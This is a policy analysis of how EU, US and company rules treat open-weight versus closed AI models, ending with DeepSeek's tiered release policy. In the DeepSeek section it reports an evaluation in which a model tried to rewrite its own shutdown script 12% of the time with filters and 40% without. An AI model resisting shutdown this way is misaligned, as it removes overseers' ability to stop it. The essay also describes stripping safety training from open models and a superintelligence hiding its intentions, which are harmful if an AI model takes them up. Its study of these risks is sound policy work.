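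- keep technical documentation, including how it tested the model and what it found, and give this to regulators on request
- provide information to companies that build products on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

A developer of an open-source model does not have to keep the technical documentation or provide the information for other companies, but it still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The Act's Recital 104 explains that publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what data went into it.

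A drawback of the exemption is that the documentation it removes includes test results, so a regulator can't use this article to demand them from a small developer that publishes a modest model. The loss is limited, since the regulator can download the model and run its own tests.

Not every open-weight model qualifies for the open-source exemptions. The licence has to allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer has to publish information about its architecture and use along with the weights. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* points out that a developer first has to work out whether its model counts as open source. Meta released Muse Spark Open under a licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets "many developers" use it for free. That wording suggests that some developers must pay or ask permission,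 in which case the model might not qualify.

The exemption ends when a model presents "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that could come from the most capable models. Under Recital 104, being transparent and open-source is then not enough to exempt a model from the duties, which is very close to MacCarthy's reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, observes that the exemption stops applying at about the capability level of a frontier release. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* similarly warns open-source developers that the exemptions "are not blank cheques".

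### How a model comes to count as a systemic risk

Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) describes two routes. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. The European Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ operations, using criteria listed in an annex to the Act.

Muse Spark Open shows how much the lower threshold matters. It has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active for each token. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token, it would reach the EU threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens:

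10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 4.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 4 × 10¹³

What Meta calls the most capable American open-weight model would reach California's threshold only after training on about 400 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. The estimate is rough because it leaves out the later stages of training, which can take a lot of computation. Still, the American model could plausibly be above the EU threshold and well below California's. V3 used about a third of the computation that the EU threshold requires, so the EU would have had to designate it individually to cover it.

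Designation is the part of the Act that depends most directly on capability. The annex's criteria include results on capability benchmarks, but also the number of registered users, and a model that people download has no register of users. *Article 51, EU AI Act* lets the Commission change the computation threshold as training methods improve. Unlike officials under the FRONTIER Act, the Commission can lower the threshold as well as raise it.

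A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. It can argue that its model does not present a systemic risk. If that fails, it takes on the further duties set out in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024). It has to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model cause harm. It also has to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. All these duties apply in the same words to open and closed models.

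### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models present systemic risk.

A company that follows the safety chapter writes a model report and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the model, its expected uses, the risks the company considered, the tests it ran, and the safeguards it chose, along with their limits. It also has to justify the decision to release the model and identify conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company attaches any reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office should normally have all this by the time the model goes on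 the market, and the company has to update the report if it learns something that undermines its reasoning. The company has to publish at most a summary of the report.

The Code has lighter requirements for a model that adds little to what is already available. A company can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through a full assessment or was on the market before the Code. To show this, the company compares the two on simple benchmarks and checks for other differences that could raise the risk, including differences in what users can do with the model. A downloadable model that scores the same as a hosted one would not automatically qualify, since users can do more with the weights than with a service.

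A second concession concerns the theft of model weights. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which turns the Code into a sample company policy, drops the requirement to protect a model's weights if a more capable open-weight model is already on the market, since there is little point in guarding a model when people can download a better one. One open release therefore lowers the security requirements for every weaker model, including closed ones. This exemption is a marginal-risk test in a law that otherwise treats open and closed models alike, and it has the problem Bengio and colleagues identified, in which each release resets the baseline for the next.

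The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, several of which publish weights for some of their models. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI are not on the list. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign in 2025. Under *Article 55, EU AI Act*, a company outside the Code has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

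The Commission therefore has the least standardised information about several of the developers whose open models matter most, but it has ways to ask for more. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's August report *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Of these powers, evaluation is the easiest to use on an open-weight model and restricting access is the hardest.

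### Duties before and after release

Using the same wording for open and closed models works best for duties a company can complete before release, since the positions of their developers differ afterward. Meta could test version 1.2 for biological and cyber abilities in the same way as version 1.1, with the same staff and at similar cost, and send a regulator the same kind of report.

| Duty | What the developer needs | Effect of publishing the weights |
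|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities | The model and skilled testers | None, but the tests should include a version without refusals |
| Send a model report | Test results and a risk assessment | None on the duty, though the assessment has to cover altered copies |
| Protect the weights | Control of every copy | The duty loses its point on release day |
| Monitor use | Records of what users do | Hosts have some of the records, and for private copies there may be none |
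| Report serious incidents | Knowledge that the model played a part | The developer depends on outsiders to tell it |
| Correct a fault | Control of the running model | Users decide whether to install the correction |

Suppose two companies release equally capable models in Europe, one as a service and the other as a download. Criminals use each model to shut down a water utility. The Code requires a company to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved. The first company can search its records, find the account and report. The second has no such records and may never learn of the attack. Both companies have complied, but the regulator may hear about only one of the attacks.

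A lawmaker could read the duty more strictly and require companies to find out how people use their models. The closed developer could do this with the records it already keeps, but the open-weight developer could not comply. Under a more lenient reading, the open-weight developer would have to do almost nothing, because it would only have to report what it happens to know. It is hard to find a reading that places the same burden on both.

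The Code partly addresses this by accepting other sources of information. Companies can follow public forums, code repositories and research papers, and can invite users and researchers to report problems. These methods will catch a modified model that someone advertises online, but not one that a careful attacker keeps private. Cloud companies can also help. Meta names seven that run Muse Spark Open for customers, and they can see requests that Meta can't. But Meta also advertises that the model runs on two Apple desktop computers, where only the user can see how it is used.

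Outsiders can learn more about what an open model is able to do than a closed one, because anyone can download it and test it directly. The Code accepts publication of the weights as one way to give outside evaluators access. But the developer of an open model knows less about what people are doing with it. Equal duties on testing make good use of outsiders' access, while equal duties on incidents do not fill the gap in the developer's knowledge. To produce equal information about both kinds of model, a law would have to require more of open-weight developers before release, or require hosts, security firms and victims to report incidents as well.

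### Whether it is worth reviewing safeguards that users can remove

Critics of equal treatment object that a safety review of an open-weight model is pointless because attackers would use the model without the safeguards it had when the regulator approved it. MacCarthy gives an example from Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that demonstrates AI risks. Yoon asked a Chinese open-weight model with its refusals removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. The demonstration does not establish that the answer would have worked in a laboratory.

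MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models. They can fine-tune a closed model if the developer allows it, or use distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. He argues that the possibility of someone removing a safeguard is no reason to leave it out.

That is true, but refusals still stop people who ask casually and would not know how to retrain a model. They also matter to the many businesses that will use a model without modifying it. A developer that skipped refusals because experts can undo them would make misuse easier for everyone else.

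But the comparison with closed models is weak. Safeguards on both kinds of model can fail, but that does not make the failures equally likely or equally easy to contain. Distillation takes many thousands of requests, which a developer can notice and block, and the copy is usually less capable than the original. A company that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training examples, test the result and close the account. An attacker who has the weights faces none of these checks.

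MacCarthy could answer the objection better by having the review examine what a model can do without its refusals. Meta already tests a version of Muse Spark 1.1 without refusal training to find the limits of the model's capabilities, and DeepSeek leaves out its server-side guardrails when it tests models it plans to open. A review based on such tests would give the government useful information about an open-weight model even if every user removed the refusals on the first day. The findings could be used to warn the people responsible for defence and to inform the decision to publish.

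The review would still need a consequence for models that fail. MacCarthy agrees and calls for banning them, with the ban enforced through the large cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face. That might keep a dangerous model away from most businesses. It would do less to stop someone who had already downloaded the model and owned suitable computers, so the review would have to happen before the weights were public.

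"The same duties" can mean two things. If it means the same tests and reports, open and closed developers can be treated alike. If it also means reducing the remaining risk to the same level, open-weight developers have a harder task, because they can count only on safeguards that survive modification. METR's sample policy has this effect for biology. It allows a company to offer a model that could guide non-experts towards a weapon capable of killing more than 100 people, provided the company checks users' identities, monitors them and filters the model's answers, but it doesn't allow the company to publish the model's weights. METR says that the Code does not prescribe this rule and that companies could choose another. Under METR's rule, Muse Spark 1.1 would probably have qualified for release as a service but not as a download.

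## The view that open-weight models should be exempt or protected

Defenders of open-weight models mostly want to stop governments from banning them, licensing them or making developers liable for what other people do with the models. Some also want open models left out of safety reviews. The Trump administration has, for now, exempted them from its review of frontier models before release, and a headline in the Washington Examiner called the exemption "a national security masterstroke". Much of the case for open models is persuasive, but it is less clear why their benefits should excuse developers from testing them and reporting the results.

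### Competition and independence from a few suppliers

In July 2026 Nvidia and 24 other companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) puts the eventual number of signatories at 235, including OpenAI, which joined late. The signatories argue that a business shouldn't have to pay frontier prices for routine work when it could run a cheaper model adapted to the job.

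Open weights also let many companies sell the same model, whereas only the developer and companies it approves can sell a closed one. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), from the free-market Manhattan Institute, explains that anyone with servers can host an open model, so hosts undercut one another and push the price towards the cost of computing.

Independence from developers also matters, apart from price. The AI Frontiers guest essay *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies have to rent essential tools from a handful of companies. A business that runs its own copy of a model can also keep its prompts and training examples from the developer, without relying on a privacy policy.

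This argument grew stronger in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Gao, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). They stayed offline until July 1, and anyone who had built a product on them had to find a substitute. No government could have withdrawn copies on customers' own machines. This makes a dangerous open model impossible for developers to recall, but it also protects people who depend on a harmless one.

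The companies making these arguments have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every model that creates demand for its chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue by selling access to closed models. These interests are a reason to check both camps' arguments, though they don't make either camp wrong.

### Scrutiny and use by defenders

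Nvidia and its co-signatories also say that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Access to the weights lets a bank's engineers look for hidden weaknesses before they build a model into a product, and lets a university test new safeguards without asking a company's permission. The signatories add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

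Hugging Face provides the best-known example. When OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

In tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. A defender analysing a live attack may need to ask how malicious code works or how an intruder would use a flaw, and a cautious closed model may decline to answer. This suggests one reason a defender might prefer an open model, though attackers have the same reason to prefer GLM-5.2.

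Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face is also a poor guide to how a hospital would cope, since it employs AI engineers and detected the intrusion itself. Its experience is good evidence that a skilled defender can benefit from open weights, but it doesn't establish whether defenders as a whole gain more than attackers.

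### The fear of leaving the field to China

American defenders of openness often argue that restrictions would hand the market to Chinese companies. The investment firm a16z, one of the letter's signatories, reports that 80% of developers building with open-source AI tools use Chinese ones. Chinese open models accounted for as much as 30% of AI use in some weeks of 2025, according to a study a16z ran with OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

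Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* attributes the spread of Chinese models mainly to quality, since people will adopt the best models wherever they come from. The Manhattan Institute emphasises price, and thinks the trend is bad for security because independent tests found Chinese models much easier to jailbreak than American ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, agrees that an American retreat would spread less safe models around the world. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* adds that foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States does to its own developers.

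Start-ups have a different worry, that officials will block the Chinese models they want to keep using. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* reports that the Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump about this in July on behalf of almost 200 companies. The Atlantic Council quotes what appears to be the same letter, which describes losing access as "a tax on intelligence" that would raise American start-ups' costs while their foreign competitors carried on as before. This is an argument against a ban on Chinese models, but a rule requiring developers to publish their test results would leave start-ups free to use them.

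The argument about compliance costs comes mainly from AI Frontiers. Many proposed laws exempt cheap models, which creates a "regulatory cliff" where a developer whose next model crosses the cost threshold suddenly faces vague standards of care and possible liability for what others do with it. Closed developers can meet these standards more easily because they control who uses their models and because regulators based the standards largely on their practices.

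New duties to report dangerous capabilities could widen the Chinese lead, but they can't have caused it, because American developers had few such duties at home when a16z recorded its figures in 2025, and SB 53 was not yet in force. Supporters of openness mostly give commercial reasons for the shortage of American open models. The Manhattan Institute says that the leading companies keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation, and that American open releases are too irregular for developers to plan around. Hedlin notes that some open-weight companies struggle to raise money because they give their main product away.

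### What the NTIA advised in 2024

President Biden's 2023 executive order told the US Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report on July 30, 2024. The agency advised the government to monitor the risks but saw no need "right now" for restrictions, Fortune (2024) reported. Straight Arrow News' *White House says no need to restrict "open-source" artificial intelligence* says the reason was that there wasn't enough evidence to justify them.

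In *Public Safety*, the report's chapter on weapons and cyberattacks, NTIA drew on a study by the research organisation RAND in which teams planned mock biological attacks with and without a language model. It concluded that no model then available, open or closed, offered uplift over information on the internet. It also noted that anyone making a pathogen needs equipment and laboratory skill as well as a design. It found the marginal risk of cyberattacks "unclear", since hackers could already download capable tools for free, and expected the largest near-term effect to be on phishing and similar tricks.

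The NTIA listed benefits of open-weight models for defenders, researchers and auditors. One example was Security-BERT, a threat-detection model that a company can run without sending sensitive data to a supplier. But the agency also observed that many developers do their most effective cyber defence research internally.

The NTIA acknowledged that safeguards could be removed, citing research in which people stripped the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Its case against restrictions depended on the models being too weak to add much danger. That argument is less convincing now, because Meta's own tests of Muse Spark 1.1 without safeguards are hard to reconcile with a finding of no uplift.

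The NTIA's advice to keep monitoring open models has held up better, but an agency can't monitor dangerous capabilities without test results, which developers have first. The NTIA also acknowledged that earlier evaluations of weapons risks might not cover every open model. Anyone who still favours its approach therefore has a reason to want developers to report their results.

### The federal review that leaves open models out

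President Trump signed a new executive order on June 2, 2026. Gao reports that it gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", based on their ability to carry out and defend against cyberattacks. In the same period, agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that would let the government and certain "trusted partners" access such models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it should not be read as creating a licensing system.

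In practice, companies may find it hard to refuse. Later in June, the government forced Anthropic's withdrawal and had OpenAI limit its GPT-5.6 models to customers whom officials approved individually. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides its model is a national security risk.

On August 4, officials presented the framework to more than ten companies at the White House. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reports that the framework excludes open models and rules out any interpretation that would restrict them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and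 Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy.

Officials did not promise that the exemption would last. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that they told the companies they were considering whether to include open models later. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that an open model might face review if its capabilities advanced suddenly.

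Accounts differ on whether the exemption covers every open model or only American ones. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) and Xinhua describe it as covering models made by US companies, while Axios and others report no such limit. The difference may have little effect, because Chinese companies have few reasons to volunteer. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Two weeks before the meeting, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, though open American models currently face no federal review.

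The exemption appears to remain in place, though outsiders can't easily check. The White House had not published the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the models the framework covers as unknown to the public.

The exclusion is hard to justify on technical grounds, because every model is closed until its developer releases it. Suppose two companies finish models with the same hacking ability. One plans to sell access, so the government asks for up to 30 days with its model. The other plans to publish the weights, so the government doesn't ask, even though it won't be able to withdraw that model later. Officials could test open models before release and still keep the promise not to restrict them afterward.

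A better defence of the exemption is that a voluntary review can turn into a permit. A developer that saw what happened in June might reasonably fear that sharing a model with the government would end in an order not to publish it. The Washington Examiner commentary makes this argument, opposing any requirement for "federal permission" before Americans publish weights. But the objection is to what officials might do with the results, so limiting their power to block a release could address it while still letting them see the results.

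### The Manhattan Institute's safe harbour

A safe harbour is a legal provision that protects companies from liability or penalties, usually if they meet certain conditions. The Manhattan Institute's proposal of October 2026 concerns antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. The leading AI companies want Congress to let them work together against security threats without being sued. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill intended to protect legitimate cooperation from that legal risk.

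The Manhattan Institute proposes an antitrust safe harbour for AI companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. Companies in the safe harbour could cooperate with their rivals on safety and against the theft and distillation of their models. The protection would cover only antitrust liability, so it would not excuse a company from reporting under a law such as SB 53 or shield it if someone misused a published model.

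A plain exemption, like the one in the federal review, applies to developers because they publish weights, and it requires nothing in return. The safe harbour, by contrast, would require a developer to let an independent evaluator examine each model before publication, so somebody outside the company would know what the model can do. How much this discloses depends on who sees the findings. Officials would get an early warning if the evaluator sent a full report to a government laboratory, but if the public learned only that the model had passed, the arrangement would work more like a certificate.

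The proposal would reach few of the developers whose models cause the most concern, because it appeals to large American companies that want to cooperate with one another. Start-ups with no such plans and most Chinese companies would gain nothing by joining, so they would have no obligations under it. The proposal also creates bad incentives. A company that never wanted to publish its weights might be happy for its models to fail the evaluation if it could keep the antitrust protection anyway. A company that did want to publish would press the evaluator to pass the model on time.

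The Trump administration may be unwilling to offer the protection. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the administration's hostile response to the companies' request for a broad antitrust exemption, which would also have let them coordinate a slowdown in development. The Manhattan Institute's version is narrower, and regular open releases would make it easier to challenge the leading companies, which might answer part of the administration's objection.

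Hedlin proposes that the federal government set criteria for performance and safety and promise a fixed sum to American companies whose open-weight models meet them, at a total cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would pay only after a model was delivered. This would suit start-ups better than antitrust protection would, and a company would presumably have to show its test results to collect the money.

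### Whether the benefits justify an exemption from reporting

A reporting duty could be worthwhile even if openness has every benefit its defenders describe. Justifying an exemption also requires showing that the duty would discourage releases, and that the loss of those releases would outweigh the value of the information. Several defenders of open weights don't argue this, and some accept forms of disclosure.

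| | Opposes | Accepts or proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and co-signatories | Bans and "premature restrictions" | Testing by a broad community, and protections tied to demonstrated harms |
| AI Frontiers | Licensing and uncertain liability | If necessary, outside evaluation before release, with findings shared with government and a documented decision |
| Washington Examiner | Federal permission to publish, and indefinite liability for others' work | Transparency about serious security incidents |
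| Manhattan Institute | Leaving open releases to occasional voluntary decisions | An independent risk evaluation before each scheduled release |
| Hedlin | A ban on open-weight models | Safety criteria for public funding, and separate rules for open models |

The AI Frontiers essay supports these duties most strongly, calling them "relatively straightforward" and finding few good public-interest objections to them. It argues that they also protect openness, because a government that gets an early "heads up" is less likely to panic and overreact later.

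Most of the individual benefits are also compatible with reporting. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers keeps its patients' data private whether or not the developer has tested the model for biological risks. Privacy would suffer only if the law made developers monitor how people use downloaded copies. Hugging Face would have lost nothing if Z.AI had published a safety framework for GLM-5.2, which The Next Web reports it did not do. Outside scrutiny could replace some of what a developer would publish, but it starts only after release, and no outsider is required to run the difficult and expensive tests.

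Competition is the benefit most at risk, because testing doesn't cost less for smaller companies. Suppose a thorough set of biological and cyber tests costs $1 million. That adds 1% for a company that has spent $100 million training a model, but it is 20 times the project's cost for a team that has spent $50,000 adapting someone else's open model. According to AI Frontiers, developers had shared more than 160,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama by August 2025. A law that required a full report on each version would end most of this work and produce more reports than any agency could read.

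That is a good argument for exempting most people who adapt models, but a weak one for exempting the company that trained the original. The exemption for adapters would still need limits. The NTIA cites a comment from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security about Evo, an open model trained on DNA. Less than a month after its release, someone had trained it further on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. If a team adds hazardous biological data to a model, the original developer's report may not cover that change.

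Liability could discourage honest reporting as well as the publication of weights. A developer that tests its model, finds a danger and publishes the weights anyway has created evidence for a later lawsuit, which it could have avoided by not testing. Lawmakers could address this with a safe harbour for disclosure that limits the use of good-faith test reports in lawsuits. This would address the concern about uncertain liability raised in AI Frontiers more directly than an exemption from reporting, which would leave developers just as exposed to lawsuits and give the government less information.

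Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that people should push for pre-emptive action only when the first warning sign would come too late. On this view, a takeover by a superintelligent AI meets that test because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready, but criminal hacking with open models does not. The argument is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime but less so for biology, where the first warning sign could be an outbreak. Even for cybercrime, waiting makes sense only if someone is collecting the warning signs, including reports of attacks and the results of capability tests.

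## The view that publishing weights should require stronger proof of safety

Supporters of a stricter standard for open weights argue that a developer should be surer that a model is safe before publishing its weights than before offering it as a service, because it can't recall published weights. This standard need not mean banning open models. DeepSeek, which built its reputation on open weights, wrote a version of the idea into its policy in December 2026.

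### The argument from irreversibility

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". No set of tests finds every danger, so developers will sometimes release a model that is more harmful than they thought. A developer can correct this mistake if it hosts the model, but once it has published the weights, the harm can go on until defenders find another way to stop it. The mistake does more harm when the weights are public, so a developer should accept a smaller chance of making it.

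A rough calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $10 million of damage a month. A company that hosts it fixes the problem after one month, while the published version does damage for 24 months, until defenders catch up. Suppose too that releasing the model in either form is worth $1 million. The release is worthwhile only if the expected damage is smaller than the benefit, so the chance that the model is dangerous has to be below:

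- hosted service: 1 ÷ (10 × 1) = 10%
- published weights: 1 ÷ (10 × 24) ≈ 0.4%

The same test results could justify offering the service but fall far short of justifying publication. Openness has its own benefits, but even if they made publishing the weights worth five times as much, the limit for publication would rise only to about 2%. The gap depends on how quickly the host notices damage. If the company took a year, the limit for its service would fall to about 0.8%, not far from the limit for published weights.

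A published model can also become more dangerous over time as people get better at altering and using its weights, so a test on release day may underestimate what the model will help someone do two years later. Even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, according to research cited by Özcan and colleagues, who note that standard tests often miss such changes.

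The contrast with hosted models has limits, because closing a hosted service does not take back a complete attack plan that someone has already got from it. An open model also adds little risk if it only matches the capabilities of models people can already download. The argument is therefore strongest for the first open model to reach a dangerous capability, and a developer that accepts the argument needs a way to tell whether its model is the first.

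Özcan and colleagues would publish a model's weights only when there is "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". They don't accept the lack of catastrophes so far as evidence of safety. They are right about future models. Astral Codex Ten's advice to wait for warning signs works only if someone can still act on them, and a developer can't withdraw weights once they are published. But a few years without a disaster are at least weak evidence that the models already in wide use are not very dangerous.

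### Degrees of release

*Beyond the Binary* describes several forms of release between fully open and fully closed, with narrower access for riskier models.

| Form of release | Models it suits | What people get |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Models that a credible standard rates as low-risk | Anyone can download the weights |
| Vetted download | Frontier models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value | Approved researchers can download the weights and must keep them secure |
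| Sandbox | Models that researchers can study without having the weights | Users work with the model in an isolated environment that somebody else controls |
| No release | Models too capable for any safe form of openness | Most of the world has no access |

Özcan and colleagues raise the last row as a possibility developers should expect. They think many existing models may still qualify for the first row.

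To justify open release, a developer would have to test its model against specific threats, such as a small group trying to make a pathogen, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. It could present its case as a safety case, a structured argument that links precise claims about a system's safety to the evidence for them. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. Özcan and colleagues also suggest pairing the institutes with security agencies, so that evaluators could use classified information without publishing it.

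The proposal is less clear about who makes the final decision. Under it, the developer should follow the best available standards, but no named body would receive its safety case and have the power to refuse the release. International certification might eventually fill this gap, though Özcan and colleagues consider it too slow for now. The proposal would therefore help a conscientious company decide whether to publish, but wouldn't stop a careless one from publishing.

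Vetted downloads have a further weakness. The model for them is the way biomedical databases such as UK Biobank share sensitive data with approved researchers. But every approved researcher gets a complete copy, and a single leak turns a restricted release into an open one. If 500 people have the weights and each has a 0.2% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is:

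1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Meta's first LLaMA model leaked online in 2023, about a week after the company began offering it to approved researchers. A sandbox avoids this problem because the weights never leave the host, but the host has to pay for the computers and supervise their use. The sandbox seems safer for a model dangerous enough to need vetting.

Some common standard would still improve on the situation in 2025. Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic had flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially posing a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's downloadable R1, updated in May 2025, scored higher on general benchmarks. Two companies with similarly capable models were therefore applying very different standards. The scores don't establish that R1 was more dangerous, since general benchmarks don't measure help with weapons. Later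 that year OpenAI delayed its open model gpt-oss for safety reasons, but under a framework it had written itself.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

In an undated explanation of how its models work, DeepSeek said it released "all model weights" under the MIT License, which lets anyone use and change them. Its policy of December 3, 2026 still commits the company to open weights, but sets conditions under which it would withhold a model's weights. Chinese reporters described the policy's 12-page summary in detail before it disappeared from the company's website the next day.

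ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that a model DeepSeek approves for its hosted service does not automatically qualify for open release.

The company tests each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation here means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale, or influencing important decision-makers. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down the model. According to 赵 (2026), in the Beijing News article *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, the tests in each area have to determine what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

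The last question can have different answers for the two channels, so DeepSeek repeats the tests without its server filters before it releases a model's weights. On November 25, Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, published an evaluation, commissioned by DeepSeek, of the company's V4-Pro model. According to ChinaTechNews, Concordia found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the company's filters and 40% of the time without them. The first figure alone would have greatly understated how often a downloaded copy, which runs without those filters, does this.

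DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models available through an API. It compares them separately in each risk area and ignores the model's overall ranking, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also reports. A model that is mediocre on average could still be the best in the world at one dangerous task. The comparison in each area gives one of three levels.

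| Level | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The standard assessment, including tests without server filters |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but weaker than the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
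| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a recorded safety margin, and approval by the committee |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek has decided a release must not reach. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Shanghai news site Guancha, traces the red lines to a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework has five types of red line across the four risk areas. Each describes where the model would run, who might misuse it or what might go wrong, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible.

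The most detailed press account, 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), reports that at L2 DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after release. Few safeguards meet that description. DeepSeek also relies on licence terms covering the harms it has identified, but these are hard to enforce against someone with a private copy. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

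The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that its members come from DeepSeek's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when it thinks it needs them. ChinaTechNews reports that the people who evaluate safety must be organisationally independent of those who manage releases. This separation should help, but both groups still work for the company.

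### One model taken through the levels

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model, Heron, and scores it out of 100 in each area. These scores only illustrate the comparison, because the real policy relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits.

| Risk area | Best open model | Best closed model | Heron without filters | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 72 | L2 |
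| Chemical and biological | 45 | 55 | 58 | L3 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 70 | 41 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 65 | 35 | L1 |

Heron's average score is 51.5, compared with about 49 for the best open model and 67.5 for the best closed model. A policy based on averages would have put Heron at L2 and missed its strength in biology.

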